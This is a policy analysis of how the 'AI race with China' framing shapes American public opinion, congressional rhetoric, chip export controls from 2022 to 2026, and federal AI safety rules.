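Most Americans say they want their country to lead in AI, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, surveyed a nationally representative panel of 2,000 people in spring 2025. It asked them to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Thirty-seven percent answered 10, 72 percent answered 6 or higher,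 and 15 percent answered below 5. When RAND asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 38 percent answered 10 and 72 percent answered 6 or higher.

RAND compared these answers with how familiar people said they were with AI applications such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars, to separate worry about China from interest in AI. After adjusting for sex, education and age, it found that people who said they were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND concluded that many Americans want the US to lead because AI looks promising, while their worry about China comes from how they see China in general.

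That is plausible, but familiarity is only a rough measure of enthusiasm, and people rated their own familiarity. A more direct test would be to ask the same people how they would feel about China leading in another technology, such as batteries. RAND also went too far in concluding that the public sees AI as a contest the country must win. Someone can want America to lead in AI, or in medicine, without thinking of it as a race. The two questions also didn't mention any trade-offs of leading. A third of American adults use the Chinese-owned app TikTok, as RAND notes, which suggests that the public's worry has limits.

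A year later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found more lukewarm opinions, though the wording was too different to show a decline. Of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, 43 percent called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too important or not at all important. Politicians in both parties use the race framing, but 54 percent of Republicans gave one of the top two answers, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. The gap between age groups was larger, with 56 percent of people over 64 and 26 percent of those under 30 giving one of those answers.

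Pew also asked which country was more advanced in AI. Thirty-six percent said China, 12 percent said the United States, 18 percent said they were about equal, and a third weren't sure. Most American estimates put China six to nine months behind, so the most common answer is probably wrong. Years of warnings about China may have encouraged that answer, but news of DeepSeek's models or Chinese robots may have too.

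Voters seem to care much less about winning the race when they have to give something up for it. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that in April 2026 a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones 2026) reported a similar result from March, but a coalition of artists' groups seeking stronger copyright protection commissioned that poll. In May 2026 Fox News found voters split on whether America should coordinate its AI rules with other countries (51 percent) or act alone (49 percent). Six in ten Democrats favored coordinating, and six in ten Republicans favored acting alone.

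The Change Research question contains the race framing, because it presents a Chinese lead as a possible result of choosing safety. Most voters chose safety anyway. To learn how many people the framing swayed, a pollster would have to leave China out of the question for a random half of the sample and compare the two halves' answers.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a more careful method to study what people want from AI rules. In December 2025 it ran a conjoint experiment in seven countries, including the United States and China. Participants judged packages of rules whose features varied at random, which shows how much each feature mattered to them. People preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, and Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, a group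 that includes both countries in the supposed race. But the experiment didn't vary whether people read about a race, so it doesn't measure the framing's effect.

### Experiments on the public

The closest test of the race framing on American opinion comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was then part of Oxford University. In a survey of 2,000 adults in June 2018, GovAI (2019) included an experiment about an arms race with China. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed such a race was beginning, with both countries investing billions of dollars in AI for weapons, surveillance and propaganda. A control group read nothing more. Each of the other three groups read a short news article, and GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* gives these results:

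| Message of the article | Person quoted | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|---|
| America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official | Little or none |
| The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk | 27% less agreement with spending more on military AI |
| The arms race could increase that risk, and AI should serve all people | Stephen Hawking | Little or none |

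People surveyed by GovAI weakly agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse. They also weakly agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if it had to give up some advantages. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so people's views on investment and cooperation were almost unrelated.

The first article is the most like today's race framing, and it hardly changed readers' views. But the control group had also just read about an arms race, so GovAI's experiment measured only what one more article added and doesn't show that the framing has no effect. If the 2,000 people were divided evenly, each group had about 500, and a difference in agreement of less than about six percentage points could easily have arisen by chance. Musk and Hawking both warned of a catastrophic war, but only the article quoting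 Musk had a clear effect, so the messenger or the wording may have mattered more than the argument.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which participants read about a crisis where China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, and decided whether to authorize a military strike. The scenario raised their estimates of future cooperation by 5 to 9 points. If it had no effect, a difference at least that large would still appear in about one in 25 experiments, so someone should repeat the study. The experiment measured what participants expected, which may differ from what they wanted. The scenario also gave them alarming new facts, so the result isn't strictly a framing effect.

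The third experiment, reported in *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, took place in China. Lee, Larsen and Wu reminded internet users there of either the competition with America in AI or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies, perhaps because they saw those companies as representing the country. This is better evidence that talk of rivalry can change attitudes, even on privacy, which has no obvious connection to foreign policy. Americans may respond differently, and being willing to share data with a company is very different from supporting a law.

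None of these experiments gave Americans the same facts with and without the race framing and then compared their support for regulating AI or funding research. In *When Do Citizens Support Industrial Policy*, Kim is studying a closely related question, how framing affects public support for the CHIPS Act, but has not yet posted results.

### An experiment on legislators

Politicians might respond to the framing differently from their voters. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly sent each office one of six versions of the email, which combined two subjects (technological competition or ethics) with three kinds of content (a story, expert information or, as a control, background on the think tank). One story was about growing competition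 between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on the links or registered for a webinar.

Schiff and Schiff (2024) report in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that stories increased engagement by 34 percent compared with the control emails, and expert information increased it by 28 percent. The competition framing attracted no more interest than the ethics framing in either party.

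This email experiment with state legislators is the best available evidence on whether the race framing helps put AI on the agenda, one of the four ways it could matter. It suggests that the framing attracts legislators' attention, but isn't unusually effective at doing so. However, a click takes almost no effort, and state legislators don't control chip exports or the defense budget. The competition emails also covered the economy, so they didn't test the race with China alone. Nobody appears to have run an experiment on whether the framing changes how members of Congress vote or what federal officials decide.

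### Who uses the language

CSET's 2020 paper *Mainframes* was one of the first systematic counts of race language. It is the study of news articles that found the 2015 peak in talk of competition. Besides the phrase "arms race", it counted historical comparisons such as "Sputnik moment", territorial language such as "supremacy", contests over resources such as a "battle for talent", and any other description of rivalry.

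They also classified whether each writer or speaker used this language to explain the state of the world, motivate a change, or criticize the framing itself. Explanation was the most common purpose, though the other two became more common over time. In the United States, people from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department most often used the framing to call for change. A reporter who describes a race may have no policy in mind, so a simple count exaggerates how much of this language is meant to persuade.

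Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined posts on Twitter (now X) and articles in *The New York Times* from 2017 through 2019. A post or article counted towards a subject if it contained at least one word from a list, and it could count towards several subjects:

| Source | Items about AI | Competition | Innovation | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | 1,477 | 13% | 28% | 28% |
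| The public | 4.9 million | 4% | 19% | 5% |
| *The New York Times* | 5,773 | 69% | 90% | 68% |

The newspaper's percentages are high partly because a long article is more likely to contain a listed word. In Congress, the share of posts about AI that mentioned competition rose over the three years from almost zero to about a quarter.

Schiff also tested whether members of Congress were following the public. When the public posted unusually often about AI in general, Congress posted about 22 percent more than normal on the subject that week. He found no such connection for posts about competition. Schiff suggests that members may have picked up the race language from military and technical experts instead. But members posted only 187 messages about competition, little more than one a week, so his test could easily have missed a modest public influence.

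How often politicians discuss a subject can be a poor guide to what they do about it. Discussion of ethics grew even faster than discussion of competition, from almost nothing to about half of Congress's posts on AI. But Schiff found in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* that broad statements about ethics often did not lead to specific policies. The government's largest measures affecting AI in the next few years were chip subsidies and export controls.

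The evidence on Congress in more recent years is mostly qualitative. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies "AI nationalism" as an assumption that senators and company witnesses shared at oversight hearings in 2023 and 2024. They treated China as a bad example as well as a rival. Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, cautioned senators against adopting regulations that China had put in place. This argument can make some rules harder to propose even if no one shows who is ahead. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), written by a witness at three hearings, argues that the race with China had become the dominant congressional concern about AI by mid-2025.

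The closest thing to a recent count is the *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief* from ICAS, a Washington think tank. In the second half of 2025, Republicans sponsored 337 China-related bills and Democrats sponsored 28. China-related bills made up a larger share of all new legislation than in the first half of the year. The count covers China policy in general, so it is weak evidence about AI in particular. Searching for the word "China" would also miss some of the most important race language, since neither Hegseth's military AI strategy nor the White House's research priorities for fiscal 2028 mentions the country.

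### What official texts put next to "safety"

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, studied which words appear near each other in American, European and Chinese AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025. They counted how often two terms appeared together in a sliding window of 15 words, then compared that with how often they would by chance. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always appear together.

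In the European texts, the closest term to "safety" was "health", with a score of 0.52. In the American texts it was "robustness", at 0.38, and in the Chinese texts, where one word means both safety and security, it was "stability", at 0.24. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different things, with Europe certifying products, America trying to make systems reliable, and China protecting social order. If they are right, the overlap that Siddiqui and colleagues found between American and Chinese policies may be shallower than it looks.

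The American result is fragile, though. "Safety" appeared in 280 windows and "robustness" in 15, out of the roughly 2,000 that the published scores imply. By chance, the two terms would have shared about two windows (280 × 15 ÷ 2,000). They shared 14, nearly seven times as many, which gives a score of ln 6.7 ÷ ln(2,000 ÷ 14), or 0.38. But each word falls inside the moving window 15 times, so a single use of "robustness" would produce all 15 of its windows, and one use is very little evidence about how America governs AI.

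The study also wasn't designed to measure race language. None of the 20 terms most closely linked to "safety" in the American texts refers to China or competition, but that result depends heavily on which texts the researchers chose. They included President Biden's executive order on AI, which is largely about managing risks, whereas President Trump's *AI Action Plan* opens by describing AI as a race.

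### Would the bill have passed anyway?

Transformer quoted Samm Sacks as saying that attaching the word "China" to anything gets it done in Washington. This can't be literally true, because members of Congress introduced 365 bills related to China in six months but enacted only 274 laws of any kind in all of 2023 and 2024. Bills that mention China might still pass more often than others.

Suppose that 11 of 100 AI bills that mention China become law, compared with 17 of 400 that don't. The China bills succeed more than twice as often. These invented figures show what might happen if a researcher also checked whether the chair of the relevant committee supported each bill:

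| | Bills that mention China | Other bills |
|---|---|---|
| Chair supports the bill | 10 of 50 pass (20%) | 10 of 50 pass (20%) |
| Chair doesn't support it | 1 of 50 passes (2%) | 7 of 350 pass (2%) |
| All bills | 11 of 100 pass (11%) | 17 of 400 pass (4%) |

Mentioning China makes no difference here once the chair's position is taken into account. The China bills do better overall only because half of them have the chair's support, compared with an eighth of the others. The opposite error is also possible: if sponsors mostly bring up China when a bill is in trouble, a persuasive argument could look useless.

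The framing's effect is even harder to establish for a single law. The CHIPS and Science Act passed the Senate by 64 votes to 33, and most bills there need 60 votes to end debate. The act could have lost four supporters and still passed, so the framing may have decided the outcome only if at least five would have opposed the act without the argument about China. Supporters also had other reasons, and the vote doesn't show which one each of them needed.

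An experiment could come closer to measuring the framing's effect. In Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 members of a southern state legislature on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and picked four at random for each legislator, so he could compare support for a bill between legislators he had briefed on it and those he hadn't. To test the race framing, a researcher could give every legislator the same facts about each bill, describe it as part of a race with China in a random half of the briefings, and record the votes. An experiment the size of Zelizer's would include about 150 briefings of each kind.

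Members of Congress would be unlikely to agree to this. A more practical study would follow bills whose sponsors added the argument about China partway through, and check whether new supporters joined soon after. It would also need to compare these with similar bills whose sponsors never used the argument, because bills often gain supporters over time anyway. Private vote counts from before and after the change would be especially useful.

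### Voters or insiders?

The evidence so far gives little reason to think the framing affects policy mainly by persuading voters. Most Americans want their country to lead, but a majority would accept stricter rules even if the US might fall behind, and the nationalist message in GovAI's experiment hardly changed participants' views. There is also no sign that Congress picked up the race framing from the public. If the government were following public opinion, it would probably regulate AI more than it does.

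If the framing does change policy, it more likely works among the officials, legislators and companies who use it with one another. Researchers know much less about these people, though they have shown that race language is common in Washington and that a story about competition can get a state legislator's office to click on a link. Only the history of particular decisions can show whether the framing has changed a federal one.

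## Chip exports to China: one framing, opposite policies

Chip exports are a useful case for examining how the race framing influences federal decisions, because two presidents kept the framing while the rules changed direction. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to Chinese companies and promised that this would keep America's lead in AI. In November 2026 his Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to rent such chips abroad. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar said the new rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

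### What the October 2022 controls restricted

The Biden administration issued its first broad controls on 7 October 2022. The Commerce Department scored chips by multiplying the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. A chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and the department would normally refuse the licence. The department included data speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another.

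The department also restricted sales of machines to Chinese factories that make advanced processors or memory, and barred Americans from helping those factories without a licence.

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a rule covering only goods shipped from the United States would have missed them. The department therefore used the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to certain foreign-made goods if their makers rely on American technology, software or tools, as nearly every advanced chip factory does.

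Transformer, drawing on a report in *Wired*, traces the controls to a few officials who had overlapped at the research center CSET and at OSTP, the White House science office. They included Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Jason Matheny, who had also worked on Eric Schmidt's AI commission. Transformer attributes the policy partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would dominate for good. But the controls came out a month before ChatGPT, and by Transformer's own account senior officials became much more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release. The belief probably explains the later tightening better than the original decision, which officials justified mainly by China's military modernization.

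### Closing the gaps

Nvidia quickly designed chips that fell just outside the limits. The A800 was as fast as the A100 but had a slower link to other chips, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, a similar adaptation of the newer H100.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department stopped using link speed to decide which chips to restrict. It also began to consider a chip's performance relative to its size, so that companies couldn't avoid the limit by combining many small chips. It extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries and to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the changes as an effort to close loopholes. Nvidia then designed the H20 chip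 to fit the new limits.

| Nvidia chip | Score | Link speed, GB per second | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence needed until the 2023 rules |
| H20 | About 2,400 | 900 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licence nearly impossible to get until January 2026, then case by case |

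In December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains. AI chips need stacks of this memory to receive data fast enough, and Chinese companies struggled to make their own. The department expanded its rules on foreign-made goods at the same time, according to Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

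A month later, the department turned to factories outside China. Chips that TSMC had made for another customer had been found in Huawei's AI processors, so the department told manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI chip unless its designer was approved or the manufacturer could show otherwise.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

In its last week, the Biden administration extended chip licensing to the whole world. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided countries into three groups:

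| Group | Examples | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 close allies | Japan, Britain, Taiwan | Few limits |
| Most other countries | India, Poland, the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027, with more for governments and companies that accepted security conditions |
| Countries under an American arms embargo | China, Russia | Refusal in nearly all cases |

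The administration also introduced the first controls on model weights, covering the most powerful closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). A customer in the middle group could still buy up to about 1,700 chips a year without drawing on its country's allowance.

Biden's officials wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries, and to keep the largest AI data centers in the United States and allied countries. They also said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". David Sacks later cited almost the same goal, a world that runs on American technology, to argue for selling chips much more freely.

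Anthropic supported the Diffusion Rule and wanted a lower limit on purchases without a licence, while Nvidia called the rule misguided. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Officials said it would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and American allies had protested. Also on 13 May, President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia, where Nvidia announced a large sale to a Saudi company.

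The withdrawal didn't loosen the controls on China. The same day, the Commerce Department warned that anyone using Huawei's most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world might be breaking American export law.

### The H20: blocked, then allowed for a share of the revenue

The Trump administration had tightened the controls on China a month before it abandoned the Diffusion Rule. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence, because China might use the chip in a supercomputer. The H20 is slow at training models, but its very fast memory makes it good at running them. Members of Congress in both parties had pressed for a ban after DeepSeek released R1 in January. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell.

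In July the administration reversed its H20 decision, a few days after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met the president. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. But he also said the chip was part of a trade deal over magnets. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called it a negotiating chip the United States had used in talks with China that spring. China had restricted exports of the rare earths used in magnets five days before the original H20 decision.

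In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales to China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. The legal basis was weak, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids charging a fee for a licence application. Later that month Nvidia said the government had not published a rule putting the payment into effect.

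The sums involved turned out to be small. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15 percent of that is about $7.5 million.

### The H200: a much better chip at 25 percent

On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, President Trump announced that he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chip, whose performance score is nearly seven times the H20's, to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take 25 percent of the sales, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips would stay off limits. The decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by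 AsiaOne.

On the same day, federal prosecutors in Houston announced a case against a network accused of smuggling H100 and H200 chips to China. The chief prosecutor said that whoever controlled these chips would control AI, and so the future. Officials were using the race with China to argue both that smuggling H200s was dangerous and that selling them was wise.

The Commerce Department put the decision into force on 15 January 2026 with BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). (BIS is its Bureau of Industry and Security.) Licences for the H200 and similar chips moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The main conditions were:

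- a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, limits that also admit AMD's MI325X, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains
- enough supply in the United States that exports wouldn't delay American customers' orders, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Eases Rules on Exports of Chips to China*
- a cap on the volume sold to China, which Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* gives as 50 percent, measured against sales to American customers
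- screening of customers by the Chinese buyer
- independent testing of the chips in the United States.

The last condition also helps the government collect its money. Chips from Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing, presumably incurring a 25 percent import tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). A tariff on imports avoids the most obvious legal objection to the H20 payment.

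Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that sales under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to BIS. David Sacks had already said in December that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). If he was right, the policy was already unlikely to succeed before the department wrote it down.

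### How many chips China bought

Companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the department approved 879,868 between December 2025 and May 2026. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the records on 19 November under a power the export control law gives him (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026).

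Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes, however, that some approved buyers joined the list only after they got their licences.

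Few of these chips reached China. The entries in the records read "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips* (2026). In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $27,000 each, that would be about 90,000 chips, or a tenth of the number approved.

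The Chinese government was the main obstacle to these shipments. According to the Reuters report on Nvidia's shipments, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing wouldn't approve large imports, though several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

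### The rule in force now

The H200 policy has not been repealed, but since 19 November 2026 the administration has also restricted how much computing power Chinese companies can rent in foreign data centers.

The rule controls the chips rather than the rental itself. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data center that supplies more than 12 million points of computing power, on the same performance score, to companies based in China or another embargoed country. That is about 760 H200s, a little over a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts sites together if they are networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster among several buildings. A data center also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers after receiving its chips.

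Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence or face possible restrictions on future exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social networks and will consider applications case by case, so this isn't a complete ban. It also tightened the rules for chip factories serving customers from restricted countries.

In the rule, the bureau lists weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation as the dangers. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own rule. The Treasury's involvement is striking because Bessent also runs the trade talks with China.

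The timing suggests another explanation. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, and CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reports that his exit increased concern about Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia. An alleged Chinese agent with whom he had a relationship worked for Megaspeed, which had bought Nvidia chips. She reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals, and some of the chips may have gone to China, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

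The scandal probably affected the date of the rule more than its content. Officials are unlikely to have written a 132-page rule in a few days, and the House had voted 369 to 22 in January for a bill to close the same loophole. But the department skipped the usual public comment period before a rule takes effect, which suggests it was in a hurry.

### Have the controls worked?

The controls have made it harder for Chinese companies to get computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Chan, the Brookings fellow, thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term, but that Chinese developers have stayed close behind, probably in part by using smuggled chips and computing rented abroad.

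Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China. In 2025 the think tank CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had entered the year before, most likely about 140,000. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis now says restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. That would be about a million chips if each needed 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. The SemiAnalysis figure is secondhand and would cover several years, so it deserves less weight than the CNAS estimate, but both suggest the smuggling is extensive.

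The same firm counts $12.58 billion in cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. If that figure is roughly right, renting abroad was also a major source of computing power for China, and the rule is already having an effect.

The controls on chipmaking machines seem to have worked better. Because China can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, its chipmakers use older ones and expose each layer of a chip several times, which costs more and spoils more chips. Chan considers the shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity to be China's main bottleneck for now. Chinese chipmakers hope to raise their advanced output fivefold within one to two years.

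In the longer run, the controls may have helped the industry they were meant to hold back. Chan says that two waves of American restrictions, the first on Huawei and ASML under Trump and the second in 2022 and 2023, accelerated China's chip programme. Huawei, which now makes about half of the Chinese AI chips sold in China, has made its latest Ascend chips more compatible with Nvidia's software so customers can switch to them more easily.

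The US approved the sale of more H200s to China in six months than Huawei expected to make of its latest Ascend model in all of 2026, but the Chinese government turned most of them away even though its companies were short of computing power. This is a problem for the argument that more sales would make Chinese developers dependent on American chips again. Sales may have kept them dependent before 2022, but their government no longer seems willing to accept that.

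### What explains the reversals?

Trade talks best explain the H20 decision, since Bessent and Lutnick said publicly that the chip was part of a bargain. They also explain why the administration suspended the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which would have extended restrictions on listed companies to firms they mostly own. The suspension began that November and was to last a year, as part of a trade truce with China. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Bessent extended the truce to 10 January 2027, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) extended the suspension to the same day. If the rule were needed to win a race with China, it should not depend on the timing of tariff negotiations.

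But a wish to please Beijing can't explain the remote access rule, which the administration announced three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). So far Beijing has held back from retaliating. It extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, and is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

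Nvidia's lobbying clearly mattered in July and December 2025. Huang had access to the president, and both decisions gave his company much of what it wanted. But Nvidia also opposed the controls of 2022 and 2023 and lost. It gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, but the administration blocked the H20 less than three months after the inauguration. The company's arguments seem to have worked when they fit another of the president's goals, such as a trade deal.

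Revenue is a weak explanation. If the 25 percent tariff applied to the full price, the $2.4 billion in sales would have raised about $600 million. Even if companies had shipped every approved chip at $27,000 each, the government would have received about $6 billion, or roughly 0.1 percent of its annual revenue. The payment was more useful politically because it let Trump present a concession to China as a good deal for taxpayers.

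Different beliefs about AGI explain part of the contrast between the two administrations. Sriram Krishnan, a Trump adviser, dismissed the expectation that AGI would arrive soon as a harmful distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong". If AGI is not imminent, there is less reason to give up sales to slow China down. But these beliefs could explain why the Trump administration blocked the H20 in April and released it in July only if its officials changed their minds about AGI in those three months, and there is no sign that they did.

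The race framing alone can't explain these reversals either, because officials used it throughout, to justify both blocking the H20 and selling it. For the H20's release and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, it looks mostly like a justification for choices with other causes. It may have influenced the 2022 controls more. Officials such as Matheny had studied the competition in AI for years and had no obvious commercial reason to restrict sales, and the controls followed from their beliefs about that competition. But their specific fears about China's military might have led them to the same policy without the race framing.

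### Did the framing narrow the options?

The race framing was present throughout, so it could still have influenced the policies that stayed the same. Neither president let China buy the best chips freely or lifted the ban on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Neither seriously considered returning to the pre-2022 approach, which mostly restricted named Chinese companies and military uses and left the rest of the market open.

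One reason officials gave up that approach was that they doubted they could tell a civilian buyer from a military one in China, where private firms are supposed to help the armed forces. That doubt would exist without any talk of a race. Other governments don't offer a clean comparison, because Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking machines in 2023 partly under American pressure.

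The options the two administrations did consider also varied widely, from rationing chips for most of the world to approving hundreds of thousands of H200s for Chinese companies, so their shared framing can't have been very restrictive.

The option most likely to have been neglected is a bargain over safety. American officials were willing to trade access to chips for rare earths, so they saw the controls as negotiable. They could also have offered China more chips in return for inspections of large data centers or limits on dangerous training runs, but there is no public sign that either administration did. The race framing may be part of the reason, since any bargain that sends China more computing power looks like giving away the lead. But the Trump administration gave away some of that lead for magnets, and it had little interest in limiting AI at home. Records of the options officials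 put to the two presidents would help settle the question, but they aren't public.

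## Safety rules for AI companies: did the framing decide them?

Officials made most of the chip decisions in private. The public record is better for AI companies' safety rules, because legislators voted on some of them and a governor published his reasons. People who invoked the race with China argued that regulation would make America lose its lead. Their argument hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, but the outcomes varied a good deal, and they sometimes lost.

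### Biden's order and its revocation

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its main safety rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president some control over industry for national defense. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department how they were protecting the model and what its safety tests had found. No known model had used that many operations at the time. They didn't need permission to train or release the model. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly, but never finalized it.

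Biden's officials thought about competition too. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists American "innovation, competition, and leadership" among the order's goals. The Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls on China two weeks before the order. The administration evidently wanted both to stay ahead of China and to have American companies report on safety.

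President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement that made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy and required agencies to undo anything they had done under the revoked order that conflicted with that aim.

The race framing predated the revocation and could have influenced it, but Republicans had given other reasons. In their July 2024 platform, they promised to repeal the order because they said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. They didn't mention China in that passage. Trump also revoked dozens of Biden's other orders on the same day, most of which had nothing to do with technology. Partisan hostility to Biden's programme is the best explanation, and the talk of dominance looks like a later justification.

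### New work for the federal testing center

The Biden administration had also set up an AI Safety Institute at NIST, the standards agency, to study and test advanced models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. The institute's future looked doubtful after February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

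On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, dropped "safety" from the institute's name, making it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The institute's staff continued to test American models by agreement with the companies, mainly for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons.

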